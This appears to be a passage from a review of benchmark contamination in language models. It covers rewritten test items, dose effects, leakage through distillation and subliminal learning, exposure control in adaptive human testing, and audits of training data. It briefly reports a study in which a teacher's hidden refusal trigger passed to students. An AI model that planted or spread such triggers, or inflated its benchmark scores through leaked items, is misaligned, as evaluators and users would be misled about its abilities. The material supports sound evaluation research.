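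The HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, a little over two standard errors. Taken at face value, the gain is general and doesn't fit the pattern of shallow generalization, but it may not extend beyond writing short Python functions, which both tests ask for.

Some of the improvement may also come from a change in answer format. Ettinger and colleagues report that the same untrained student scores 77.2 per cent on HumanEvalPlus, which uses HumanEval's problems with stricter checks. A model should score lower on the stricter version, yet Spiesberger and colleagues measured only 55.3 on the ordinary one. Something in their prompts or scoring evidently held the model back, so the rise to 67.0 may partly reflect ability it already had. However, training on exact copies should have taught much the same answer format, and the HumanEval score fell slightly, to 49.2. Scoring both trained students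 in the setting where the untrained student reaches 77 would help settle the question.

### ZebraLogic: a test the student had already met

Training on exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles raised scores by 11.5 points on the exposed half and 6.5 on the secure half. Reworded puzzles made almost no difference, and puzzles that were shuffled, re-themed and reworded lowered scores on both halves by about 9 points. The researchers tentatively suggest that changing the theme also changed the teacher's reasoning, and that all three changes together made the training data too different from the test. Another possible reason is that grid puzzles offer no shortcut like the one in MuSR, since even a solver who knows the method must carry out a long chain of deductions without a mistake.

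The results for exact copies are hard to interpret because Olmo had already trained on much of this benchmark. The data for its last training stage, reinforcement learning, included exact duplicates of at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic test set, an error the developers have since corrected. In their report, the model scored 18.0 per cent after the first stage of instruction training, 28.4 after the second and 32.9 after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last increase to the leaked puzzles. The leak also exposed many puzzles in the "secure" half. The 6.5-point gain there could be specific to the benchmark, or the new training could have helped the model recall puzzles it had already seen.

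The measured gain also depends heavily on the comparison model. Olmo's score fell to 22.9 per cent after it was trained on the most similar texts in its own data, which were mostly much easier grid puzzles. Training on exact copies raised the score on the secure half by 6.5 points compared with the untrained model, but by 20.5 points compared with this student. Neither figure is quite right, because neither comparison model had received equally suitable training without the duplicates.

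The two halves of a benchmark may also differ in difficulty. *LeakScale* (2026) deals with this by training two sets of added weights on opposite, balanced halves, so every item is exposed for one student and secure for the other.

### Why a secure half is not enough

If a developer trained a student on half of MuSR and its score on the other half rose by 21 points, the gain would give no reason to expect better reasoning about evidence in general, because the same rule solves both halves. The developer could still truthfully say that the student had never trained on the questions in the second half.

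Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised scores on the exposed and secure halves by similar amounts, as training on MuSR duplicates had. But the MBPP student's HumanEval score also rose by nearly 12 points, while the MuSR student's TrueDetective score hardly changed. An evaluator who compared only the two halves could not have told which student had improved on other benchmarks.

### A smaller dose among ordinary training data

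The students in these experiments trained only on benchmark material. To imitate accidental contamination, Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary instruction data. They estimated from a search of Olmo's data that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item, so they used that rate for MuSR.

The experiment began with 10,000 clean examples. In a second version of the data, 500 of these were replaced with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. A third version contained 500 exact copies instead. Three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, were trained for ten passes over the data. The table gives the final scores, averaged over 20 answers per question.

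| Student and half of MuSR | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, exposed | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, secure | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, exposed | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, secure | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, exposed | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, secure | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

On secure mysteries, the students trained on semantic duplicates outscored their clean counterparts by 11.4 points for Olmo (p = 0.037), 9.9 for Qwen3 (p < 0.001) and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 (p = 0.009). All three differences are statistically significant.

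The Olmo result is the least secure. After five passes, the clean student was slightly ahead, at 57.4 per cent against 56.5. By the tenth, the contaminated student had risen to 62.4 and the clean one had fallen to 51.0. That fall accounts for 6.4 of the 11.4 points between them. If the fall was specific to that training run, the real advantage is nearer 5 points. If ten passes over this data would lower any Olmo model's score, and the duplicates offset the drop, 11.4 is the fairer figure. The significance tests can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because they compare answers question by question and don't measure variation between training runs. The two Qwen models don't have this problem, since their clean versions improved with training.

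Both Qwen students learned the exact copies of the mysteries almost perfectly. With the clean scores subtracted, training on exact copies put the exposed half 23 to 32 points ahead of the secure half, while training on semantic duplicates put it only 3 to 6 points ahead. With 125 questions in each half, a difference of 3 to 6 points is hard to tell from chance. An evaluator who compares exposed and secure items will therefore readily notice verbatim copying but can easily miss training on rewritten questions.

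Memorising some mysteries didn't stop a student from learning how to solve others, either. Trained on exact copies, Qwen3.5 reached 100 per cent on the copied half and did as well on the secure half as it had with semantic duplicates. In the first MuSR experiment, exact copies produced no gap between the halves. That experiment used LoRA, an instruction-tuned student and fewer passes, and any of these could explain the difference.

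On TrueDetective, the Olmo students again stayed near chance, but the Qwen3 student trained with semantic duplicates improved modestly. This is a small sign that some of what students learn from MuSR may carry over.

The amount of duplication is realistic only in a limited sense. The rate comes from beginners' programming exercises, which people often write about, but the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's instruction data. They also duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, so 5 per cent of the training examples were MuSR stories. Over ten passes, the student was trained on some version of each exposed mystery 40 times.

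### How the effect depends on dose

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, varied the amount of contamination much more widely. They pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the share of problems solved. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached their ceiling at the highest numbers of copies. For the largest model, 100 copies amount to about 2 per cent of the training text.

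Contamination showed up earlier in the models' probabilities than in their scores. With even one copy of the test set in the training data, nearly all the models predicted the reference solutions better than the researchers estimated an uncontaminated model could with unlimited computing power. That estimate extrapolates a long way from small models, but the comparison suggests that a leak can be measurable well before it changes a score. Larger models also benefited more from the same number of copies.

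Almost everything these models learned was specific to the test items. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the largest model never solved more than 0.04 per cent of them at any dose. The memorised solutions were also fragile. At 1,000 copies, sampling each token from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one cut the score by a factor of up to 40.

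This result is compatible with the MuSR results, where rewritten questions worked as well as copies. The uncontaminated version of the largest model also solved only 0.04 per cent of the reworded problems. Models this small can't do competition mathematics, so they could score only by memorising. Olmo could already solve many MuSR mysteries and needed only a better method. The threshold of about 100 copies is therefore a poor guide for larger students, especially ones that learn from worked answers. The Qwen students were more than 20 times the size of Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model, and seeing each exposed mystery 40 times was enough to raise their scores on other mysteries by about 10 points.

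Later training on fresh text weakens the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues extended pretraining to as much as 16 times the usual length. Lightly contaminated models became better at predicting the MATH solutions, as expected with more training, but heavily contaminated ones became worse because the new text diluted the copies. Extra training began to hurt predictions at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at a single copy for the 93-million-parameter model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports similar forgetting in models whose pretraining data included answers to questions from seven benchmarks. With 144 repetitions, however, the effect was still statistically significant after extensive further training.

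Finetuning can improve or worsen a model's benchmark performance. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's official training split. This improved predictions of the test solutions for models whose training data had included fewer than 10 copies of the test set, made no difference at 10, and worsened predictions above that. The researchers think the models learned some mathematics but forgot memorised solutions, and that the forgetting mattered more in such small models. If the same happens in distillation, a student that had already memorised part of a benchmark could become more skilled and still score lower on it.

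## How a teacher passes on benchmark knowledge without the questions

In the experiments so far, the model trained on the test questions or on rewritten versions of them. A student can also gain on a benchmark when only its teacher trained on them, because the teacher's outputs reflect what it learned. This can easily happen by accident. Developers often don't know what their teacher model trained on, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that some base models can recite test items. *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) also cites a review in which about 42 per cent of the papers examined had exposed benchmark data to models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

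### Test answers that travel through medical questions

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji gave the first controlled demonstration. They trained teachers on the test questions and answers of GPQA Diamond or of MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. They then trained students on 20,000 questions from a different source, either MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, or RACE, a reading comprehension test. The students never trained on the benchmark. Their loss combined two terms:

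loss = (1 − α) × (error against the correct answers) + α × (error against the teacher's scores)

At α = 0 the student learns without the teacher, and at α = 1 it learns only by imitating the teacher. The table gives the percentage correct for α = 1 and MedMCQA.

| Student | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer BERT, no contaminated teacher | 25.8 | 25.3 |
| Two-layer BERT, contaminated teacher | 73.9 | 62.3 |
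| Two-layer GPT-2, no contaminated teacher | 26.8 | 25.1 |
| Two-layer GPT-2, contaminated teacher | 43.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, contaminated teacher | 35.9 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, contaminated teacher | 39.4 | 47.5 |

The researchers used a version of BERT, an early language model, cut down to two layers. Its score almost matched the 77.3 per cent that OpenAI reported for its reasoning model o1. A network this small can't do graduate-level science, so practically all of its 48-point gain is score inflation. The Llama results are harder to use, because the study gives no scores for Llama students without a contaminated teacher, and those models may do better than chance without one.

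The effect of α is the best evidence that the answers came from the teacher. With the same medical questions, the BERT student scored 25.8 per cent on GPQA at α = 0, 48.5 at α = 0.1 and 74.8 at α = 1. The medical content helped but wasn't essential, since the student still reached 49.0 per cent when the researchers replaced every question and answer option with random characters. When they replaced all of them with strings of the letter "a", it scored 28.7. The researchers count this as above chance, but it is little more than one standard error above 25 per cent.

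The leak also survived repeated distillation. When each student became the teacher of the next, the fifth student still scored 72.2 per cent at α = 1. At α = 0.6, where the correct medical answers also influenced training, the score fell from 70.7 to 54.0 per cent over the five rounds. A developer may therefore need to know about the teacher's own teachers too.

### Why a teacher's scores reveal answers to other questions

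Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, studied a case simple enough to work out exactly. The teacher describes each input by d numbers and computes a score

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where the w's are its learned weights. It assigns the input to one of two classes according to the sign of z. The researchers used random inputs with random labels, so the teacher had no pattern to learn and could only memorise, which a teacher of this kind can do for up to about 2d items.

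A student that trains on the labels of some items learns nothing about the others. If it trains on the teacher's scores instead, each item provides one linear equation in the teacher's d unknown weights. With d independent equations, the student can solve for all the weights and reproduce the teacher's answer to any input. In one experiment, d was 1,600 and the teacher had memorised about 2,000 labels. A student trained on the scores for four-fifths of the items got at least 99 per cent of the rest right.

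Behrens and Zdeborová found a weaker version of this in GPT-2. Their teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. Students then learned the teacher's probabilities for 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the sequences. They scored 21, 52 and 65 per cent respectively on the sequences left out, where guessing would score 0.1 per cent. Random labels leave no skill to acquire, so these gains are entirely item-specific. However, the setting favoured this transfer because the students trained on the same kind of sequence as the ones left out.

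Word-for-word memory is much harder to pass on. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher, a distilled student and an ordinary model of the student's size on the same million web texts. The teacher could continue 1,955 of these texts exactly for 50 tokens when the ordinary model could not. The student could do this for only 18 of those 1,955. Sequence distillation passed on 2.7 times as many such texts as logit distillation, but the number was still small. Choosing the right option out of four takes far less information than reproducing 50 tokens, so a student might pick up benchmark answers from its teacher without being able to recite any of the questions.

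A teacher can also leak a benchmark through the order in which it ranks documents, without passing on its numerical scores. In *Training on the Test Model*, Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney (2024) trained pairs of search-ranking models as teachers. The teachers in each pair differed only in whether their training data included a test collection, which made up less than 0.1 per cent of the examples. The students were tested on a collection of medical searches about COVID-19, with the quality of their first ten results measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Students that learned from the contaminated teacher's scores reached 0.657, against 0.606 with the clean teacher. Students that learned only the teacher's ranking order reached 0.718, against 0.604. Mean average precision, which covers more of the ranking, fell by nearly half in both cases, so the students had hardly become better at searching.

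### Number sequences and unrelated answers

The BERT students still trained on multiple-choice questions and imitated the teacher's scores for the answer options. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov and colleagues removed both the questions and the option scores. They trained each student in four ways. The material was either 3,000 number sequences or the teacher's answers to 3,000 everyday questions from the public Dolly collection, and the student trained either on the teacher's text alone or on the teacher's probabilities for that text. To produce a number sequence, the teacher continued a prompt such as "762, 352, 147, 287" with up to ten more numbers.

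The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, and each taught a student of its own size and a smaller one. For GPQA, the researchers trained the teachers on the whole main set, which includes the Diamond questions used for testing. The teachers learned to reply with a single letter, and the researchers reshuffled the answer options before testing so that memorising the letter alone wouldn't help. After training, the Qwen teacher scored 56.6 per cent on Diamond and the Gemma teacher scored 64.7 per cent.

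The next table shows how many of the 198 questions each student answered correctly. "Clean teacher" means the original Qwen3-1.7B with no GPQA training. The researchers ran this control only for the smaller Qwen student.

| Student | Before | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48 | 54 | 52 | 54 | 59 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52 | 59 | 58 | 62 | 59 |
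| Qwen3-0.6B, clean teacher | 52 | 56 | 56 | 52 | 51 |
| Gemma-4B | 58 | 62 | 57 | 71 | 71 |
| Gemma-2B | 50 | 58 | 56 | 59 | 57 |

For ARC-Challenge, the teachers trained only on the 1,119 questions of the official training split, and the students were evaluated on the test split. These are the results for Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 50.0 per cent before distillation.

| Teacher | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
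|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 47.4 | 52.0 | 49.2 | 49.0 |
| Trained on ARC | 56.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 56.7 |

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that benchmark knowledge passes from teacher to student in all four kinds of training, even when the student is trained only on numbers. They also gave some teachers a hidden trigger for refusing requests. Students picked it up from probabilities but hardly at all from text, so some of what a teacher has learned passes on more easily than the rest.

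### Why the GPQA result is weak and the ARC result is not a leak

In the headline GPQA result for number sequences, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 26.26 to 29.80 per cent. That is seven more correct answers, and the standard error of a single score is about six answers. Distillation from the clean teacher accounts for four of the seven, so the contaminated teacher's advantage over the clean one is three questions, or two when the student learned from probabilities.

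With the Dolly answers, the advantage over the clean teacher grows to ten and eight questions. This is more suggestive, but ten questions is only about 1.6 standard errors, even if the two students' answers correlate at 0.5. Gemma-4B has the largest gains in the table, at 13 questions, or about two standard errors under the same assumption, but it has no clean-teacher control.

Scores rose in 15 of the 16 comparisons with the untrained students, but these comparisons aren't independent. They all use the same 198 questions, and the four results for each student share one starting score. If that score was low by chance, all four gains will be too large. Each result also comes from a single training run.

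Even a larger difference would not prove that answers had leaked. Unlike the clean teacher, the GPQA teacher had practised answering science questions with a single letter. A student might have learned that habit, or some general science, without learning the answer to any particular question. A better control would be a teacher trained in the same format on the 250 questions in the main set that are not in Diamond. It would learn the habit and much of the science but none of the tested items.

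The ARC results are much clearer. The percentages match the full test split of 1,172 questions, where a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 points. In three of the four conditions, the ARC-trained teacher's advantage over the clean one is between 7.7 and 8.9 points, roughly four standard errors of the difference even if the scores are treated as independent. In the fourth, probabilities on number sequences, the advantage is 3.5 points and less certain.

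But the ARC teacher had not trained on the test questions, so it had no leaked answers to pass on, and the gain counts as transfer of task knowledge. Part of the gain may again come from familiarity with single-letter answers.

The Gemma students barely improved on ARC, which the researchers attribute to high starting scores. A simpler reason may be that Gemma-4B, as a teacher, had no measurable improvement to pass on. It scored 89.4 per cent before any ARC training and 88.6 after it.

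### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the closest known phenomenon to number sequences improving answers to science questions. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it write number sequences, and removed any that explicitly referred to the trait. A student trained on the remaining sequences also came to prefer owls. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, though some effects differed in size.

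Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise, depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + Δ the teacher's weights after its special training. If Δ is small, the teacher's output on some input differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The product of this direction with Δ is

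Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the step never takes the student away from the teacher's weights. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. It doesn't show how much of a particular ability comes along. If the student starts from different weights, Δ no longer describes the gap between the two models and the guarantee disappears.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that skills can pass from teacher to student too, although they are more complex than preferences. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then trained a copy of the original model on the trained model's answers to 11,000 unrelated prompts. On 3,300 new counting questions, the student's accuracy rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, averaged over three runs. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of both models, the student reached 59.8 per cent. A control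 student whose teacher had not been trained to count scored 26.6 per cent. The best instruction the researchers could write for the original model raised its accuracy to only 29.8 per cent, so the students had probably learned more than how to reply. This is better evidence than the GPQA experiment that unrelated text can transfer a real ability.

Results from a harder task in the same study support the suspicion about answer formats. The teacher learned to predict the four outputs of a small random neural network. Students trained on text the teacher wrote about other things learned to reply with four numbers every time, which the original model almost never did. However, their predictions were no better than always giving the average. Only students trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of the skill.

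Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found it only with low-rank training methods such as LoRA, whereas Mansurov and colleagues updated all their students' weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found it with full training in a 160-million-parameter model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or disappears if the system prompt changes between training and testing. If benchmark knowledge behaves the same way, a student's inflated score might depend on the evaluator's prompt.

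### Students from a different model family

Many students come from a different family than their teacher, such as a Llama model trained on text from a Qwen model, and the hidden route should be much weaker for them. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for its control. The same model scored 80.9 per cent when trained directly on the task, so it was capable of learning to count letters.

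A teacher can still pass on a preference to a student with a different base model, but the effect is much weaker. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of the students gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, only 14 per cent of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 2.5 points. If skills behave like preferences, this effect is far too small to explain a large rise in a benchmark score.

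The ARC experiment doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Models of different sizes can't share starting weights, yet Qwen3-0.6B gained more from the 1.7B teacher's number sequences than the 1.7B student did (6.3 points against 3.1). The smaller student had more room to improve, which may explain its larger gain. The two models may also be unusually alike, since Qwen's developers used distillation to build their smaller models. Neither explanation has been tested, and neither *Data Laundering* nor *Selective Transfer* paired a teacher with a student from another family.

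A student from a different model family can still learn what the teacher writes in plain words. If a teacher has learned from GPQA that a certain reaction gives a certain product, it may mention that fact when asked to write chemistry lessons, and any student trained on those lessons can learn it. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. For a student from another family, the teacher's science writing is therefore a more likely source of leaked answers than its number sequences.

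### Which checks still work

Searching the student's training data for test questions can't detect this kind of leak, because the data contain none. Better search methods would not help when the data are number sequences or random characters. Asking the student to recite the benchmark is also unlikely to work, because little verbatim memory passes from teacher to student. Searching the teacher's training data could find the source, and Mansurov, Sakip and Aji recommend using teachers whose data are known, which rules out most commercial models.

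New questions can still help detect leaked answers, because no teacher can pass on answers to questions written after its training ended. If a student's gain comes from leaked answers, it should shrink or vanish on new questions of the same difficulty, however the answers reached the student. Questions that have always been private serve the same purpose. But Mansurov, Sakip and Aji point out that outsiders can't correct errors in a private benchmark as they did with MMLU. The questions also stop being private if someone runs them through a commercial teacher whose developer keeps the inputs.

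A developer who controls the teacher can also repeat the distillation with a clean teacher. Both teachers should start from the same base model and be trained on the same answer format, and the students should train on responses to the same prompts. The comparison needs several training runs and a much larger test than GPQA Diamond. If the two students score near 30 per cent and their answers correlate at 0.5, the test would need about 900 questions for a three-point difference to reach significance.

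An outside evaluator usually can't obtain a clean version of the teacher, but can test the existing teacher on both the published questions and fresh ones. If it does equally well on both, it probably has few memorised answers to pass on. Fresh questions are also useful to a developer who has run the clean-teacher comparison, because a gap in that comparison doesn't by itself show whether the cause is leaked answers or task knowledge. In the ARC experiment, the gap was large although no test item had leaked.

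## Item exposure: how much of the test the student has met

To separate an item-specific gain from a broader one, an evaluator has to know which items reached the student. Programmes that test people face a related problem and try to control it in advance. An item's exposure rate in these programmes is the share of test takers who see it. If 2,000 of 10,000 test takers see an item, its exposure rate is 20 per cent. Anyone who sees the item could remember it and pass it on, so a programme that reuses its items tries to keep every rate low.

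### How adaptive tests limit exposure

The problem is most serious in computerised adaptive tests, which choose each question in the light of the candidate's earlier answers. After every answer, the computer updates its estimate of the candidate's ability and looks for the item that will improve the estimate most. In the two-parameter model, the information an item provides at ability θ is

I(θ) = a² P(θ) (1 − P(θ))

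where a is the item's discrimination and P(θ) is the chance of a correct answer. Information is highest when ability equals difficulty and P is one half. An item with discrimination 2 then provides 1 unit of information, and an item with discrimination 1 provides only 0.25. An algorithm that always takes the most informative item therefore keeps returning to the same few. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, gives an example with a 30-item test and a pool of 300, in which the algorithm overuses the most discriminating items and rarely touches the rest. Candidates may then memorise the popular items and pass them on to others, as *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives* warns.

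The best-known remedy, which Sympson and Hetter published in 1985, separates selecting an item from administering it. Han describes it with three probabilities:

P(A) = P(A | S) × P(S)

P(S) is the probability that the algorithm selects the item for a randomly chosen test taker, P(A | S) is the probability that the computer administers the item once selected, and P(A) is the exposure rate. The programme chooses a ceiling r for the exposure rate and finds suitable values of P(A | S) by simulation:

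1. Set P(A | S) to 1 for every item, simulate many test takers, and record how often the algorithm selects each item.
2. Wherever P(S) is above r, set P(A | S) to r / P(S). Set it to 1 for all other items.
3. Simulate again with the new values, and repeat until the highest exposure rate settles near r.

In the live test, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 each time the algorithm selects an item. If the number is below the item's P(A | S), the candidate gets the item. If not, the algorithm moves to the next best one.

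Suppose the ceiling is 20 per cent and the algorithm selects item A for 60 per cent of test takers. P(A | S) becomes 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, and 40 per cent of all test takers move on to another item. If that is always item B, which the algorithm already selected for a different 10 per cent, B's selection rate rises to 50 per cent. The next round sets B's P(A | S) to 0.4, which sends 30 per cent of test takers to a third item, so one simulation isn't enough.

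The method is still in use. Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, describe a version for the Duolingo English Test that draws each item at random, with probability proportional to

w × I^β

where I is the item's expected information and w is a weight that holds down the exposure of that item. With β = 0 and equal weights, every item is equally likely, and with a very large β the test almost always picks the most informative one. A common ceiling for high-stakes tests is about 20 per cent, but the researchers aimed for 1 per cent. In 100,000 simulated sessions, the highest exposure rates came out between 1.09 and 1.24 per cent, so the control is approximate. They also limited exposure within each ability group to 10 per cent, since an item can be rare overall and still familiar to most candidates of one level. The highest rate in any group was about 6 per cent.

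The Sympson-Hetter method limits how often popular items are used but may do little to increase the use of neglected ones, according to *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024). *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) describes a simpler method, in which the algorithm can choose only from a randomly drawn sub-pool. If each sub-pool contains a fifth of the items on every topic, no item can reach more than 20 per cent of test takers on average, regardless of how the algorithm chooses.

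Programmes also spread exposure over time. They can divide their items into several pools and rotate them, so that this month's candidates mostly see different items from last month's. They retire items that too many people have seen or that no longer measure well, and write replacements. A new item traditionally needs hundreds of answers before its difficulty is known well enough for scoring. Sharpnack and colleagues designed their system partly to collect those answers during the live test.

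All these methods assume that candidates don't pool what they remember. If every item has an exposure rate of 20 per cent, a candidate who has learned all the items that one earlier candidate saw will recognise about 20 per cent of the test. With notes from five earlier candidates, the share rises to 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵), if each saw an independent selection of items. Even if exposure is capped at 1 per cent, notes from 100 candidates would cover 63 per cent of the test.

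In 2002 Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, found that candidates were memorising questions from the computer-based test on a large scale. Websites in East Asia offered the reconstructed questions while ETS was still using them. ETS suspended the computer version in China, Taiwan and South Korea and returned to paper. A paper test exposes each item to everyone who takes it, but they all take it at the same sitting, and the programme can retire the whole paper afterwards.

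### From exposure rate to dose

Unlike a managed item pool, a public benchmark makes every question available to every developer all the time, and the questions usually stay the same for years. A single training run can expose a student to all 448 GPQA questions. How much a particular student has met an item (the dose) therefore matters more than the share of models that have met it.

The dose depends on the number of copies of the test item in the training data multiplied by the number of epochs, or passes over the data. It also depends on how closely the copies match the item's wording, for which there is no agreed scale, and on how much other text dilutes them. The same dose can affect a small model and a large one very differently, as the experiments with rewritten questions showed.

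The share of the training data that matches a benchmark is a poor measure of how often the student has seen each question. If a GPQA question takes 200 tokens, 100 copies of all 448 questions come to about 9 million tokens, or 0.00014 per cent of a training pool of 6.3 trillion. A developer could reasonably call this share negligible even though the student would have trained on every question 100 times.

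A testing programme can look up an item's exposure because its computers record every question they administer. A developer has the training data but can't read trillions of tokens, so they have to estimate exposure by searching the data.

### Three ways to search training data

The cheapest search looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A typical measure is

overlap = n-grams of the test item that also appear in the training text / all n-grams of the test item

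A 20-word question contains thirteen 8-grams and eight 13-grams. A verbatim copy preserves all of them, even inside a much longer document. But changing only the tenth word removes every 13-gram, and changing the eighth and sixteenth words removes every 8-gram. Lowering n makes the search harder to evade but produces more false alarms, because exam questions share many stock phrases.

An embedding search compares meanings. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, a vector, and gives texts with similar content vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure for two vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

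cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two texts' embedding vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. It can reveal a paraphrase or translation that shares no phrase with the original, but it is also high for texts that share only a topic or style. For example, an embedding model may produce very similar vectors for two questions about reaction products, even though knowing the answer to one doesn't help with the other.

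The most accurate of these methods, which also takes the most compute, is to have a language model read both texts and judge whether they are semantic duplicates. Checking every pair of a test item and a training text this way is infeasible, so auditors use n-grams or embeddings to find likely candidates and have the model judge only those.

### Searching the data of Olmo 3

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports an unusually large search of this kind. The researchers embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 per cent sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. The embedding took about two days on eight H100 processors. For each item in MBPP and CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, they selected the most similar 0.1 per cent of texts from each of five training datasets. Gemini 3 Flash then judged 100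 candidates per dataset, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs it flagged.

Even among these top candidates, similarity alone didn't establish whether a pair was a duplicate. Almost none of the pairs at the lower end of the range were duplicates, while between 60 and 85 per cent were above a cosine of 0.8. Only 28.4 per cent of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9 per cent had at least one among the 100 closest matches per dataset. An audit that checked only the closest match would have missed well over half of the affected problems.

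The researchers checked the first judge against 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96 per cent of the exact or equivalent pairs. When one task was only part of the other, it missed 30.4 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5 per cent of the MBPP pairs. It also counted up to 5.5 per cent of the non-duplicates as duplicates. Because of the misses, the researchers call their prevalence figures lower bounds.

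That description is too strong for CodeForces, because the count of problems with at least one duplicate is very sensitive to false alarms. The judges checked 100 candidates from each of five datasets, which gave them 500 chances per problem to make a mistake. If they wrongly accepted only 0.3 per cent of non-duplicates, and the errors were independent, 78 per cent of problems would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. The 75.9 per cent figure therefore depends on how many of the first judge's mistakes the second one corrected. The finding that every MBPP exercise has a duplicate is easier to believe, since exercises such as flattening a nested list are standard material for beginners.

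The researchers then ran published decontamination filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the percentage of pairs each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4's search for shared 50-character strings | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3's search for shared 13-grams | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
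| Near-duplicate search plus 13-gram overlap | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| All tested filters together | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The last row also includes two methods designed for program code, which the researchers tried only on MBPP. Each removed about 0.2 per cent of the pairs.

The filters may catch a larger share of all contamination than the tenth found here. Olmo's developers had already filtered their data, which may have removed many of the easiest copies before the search began. The study's broad definition of a duplicate also includes more general problems, which the filters' designers never meant to remove. But a teacher model produces just such paraphrases and more general problems when a developer asks it for exercises in the style of a benchmark. A developer's assurance that its data passed an n-gram filter is therefore weak evidence that a distilled student has not met the items.

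### The audit of Nemotron 3.5

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more demanding check by a developer on its own data. Both models are distilled from larger Nemotron models, and much of their later training data consists of answers by other companies' models, such as Kimi K3. NVIDIA compared this post-training data with the questions of 30 benchmarks in four steps:

1. Reduce each training example to its problem statement and strip out standard wording that recurs throughout a dataset.
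2. Compare it with every benchmark question, using shared 8-grams and 13-grams and the cosine similarity of the best-matching passages of 512 bytes.
3. For each question, keep the 20 candidates with the highest combined score and the top two on each separate measure. Drop any with both a similarity below 0.75 and an n-gram overlap below 0.5.
4. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining pair, name the relationship and rate the unfair advantage from 0 to 4. Remove the training example if the judge calls it contamination and gives a rating of 3 or 4.

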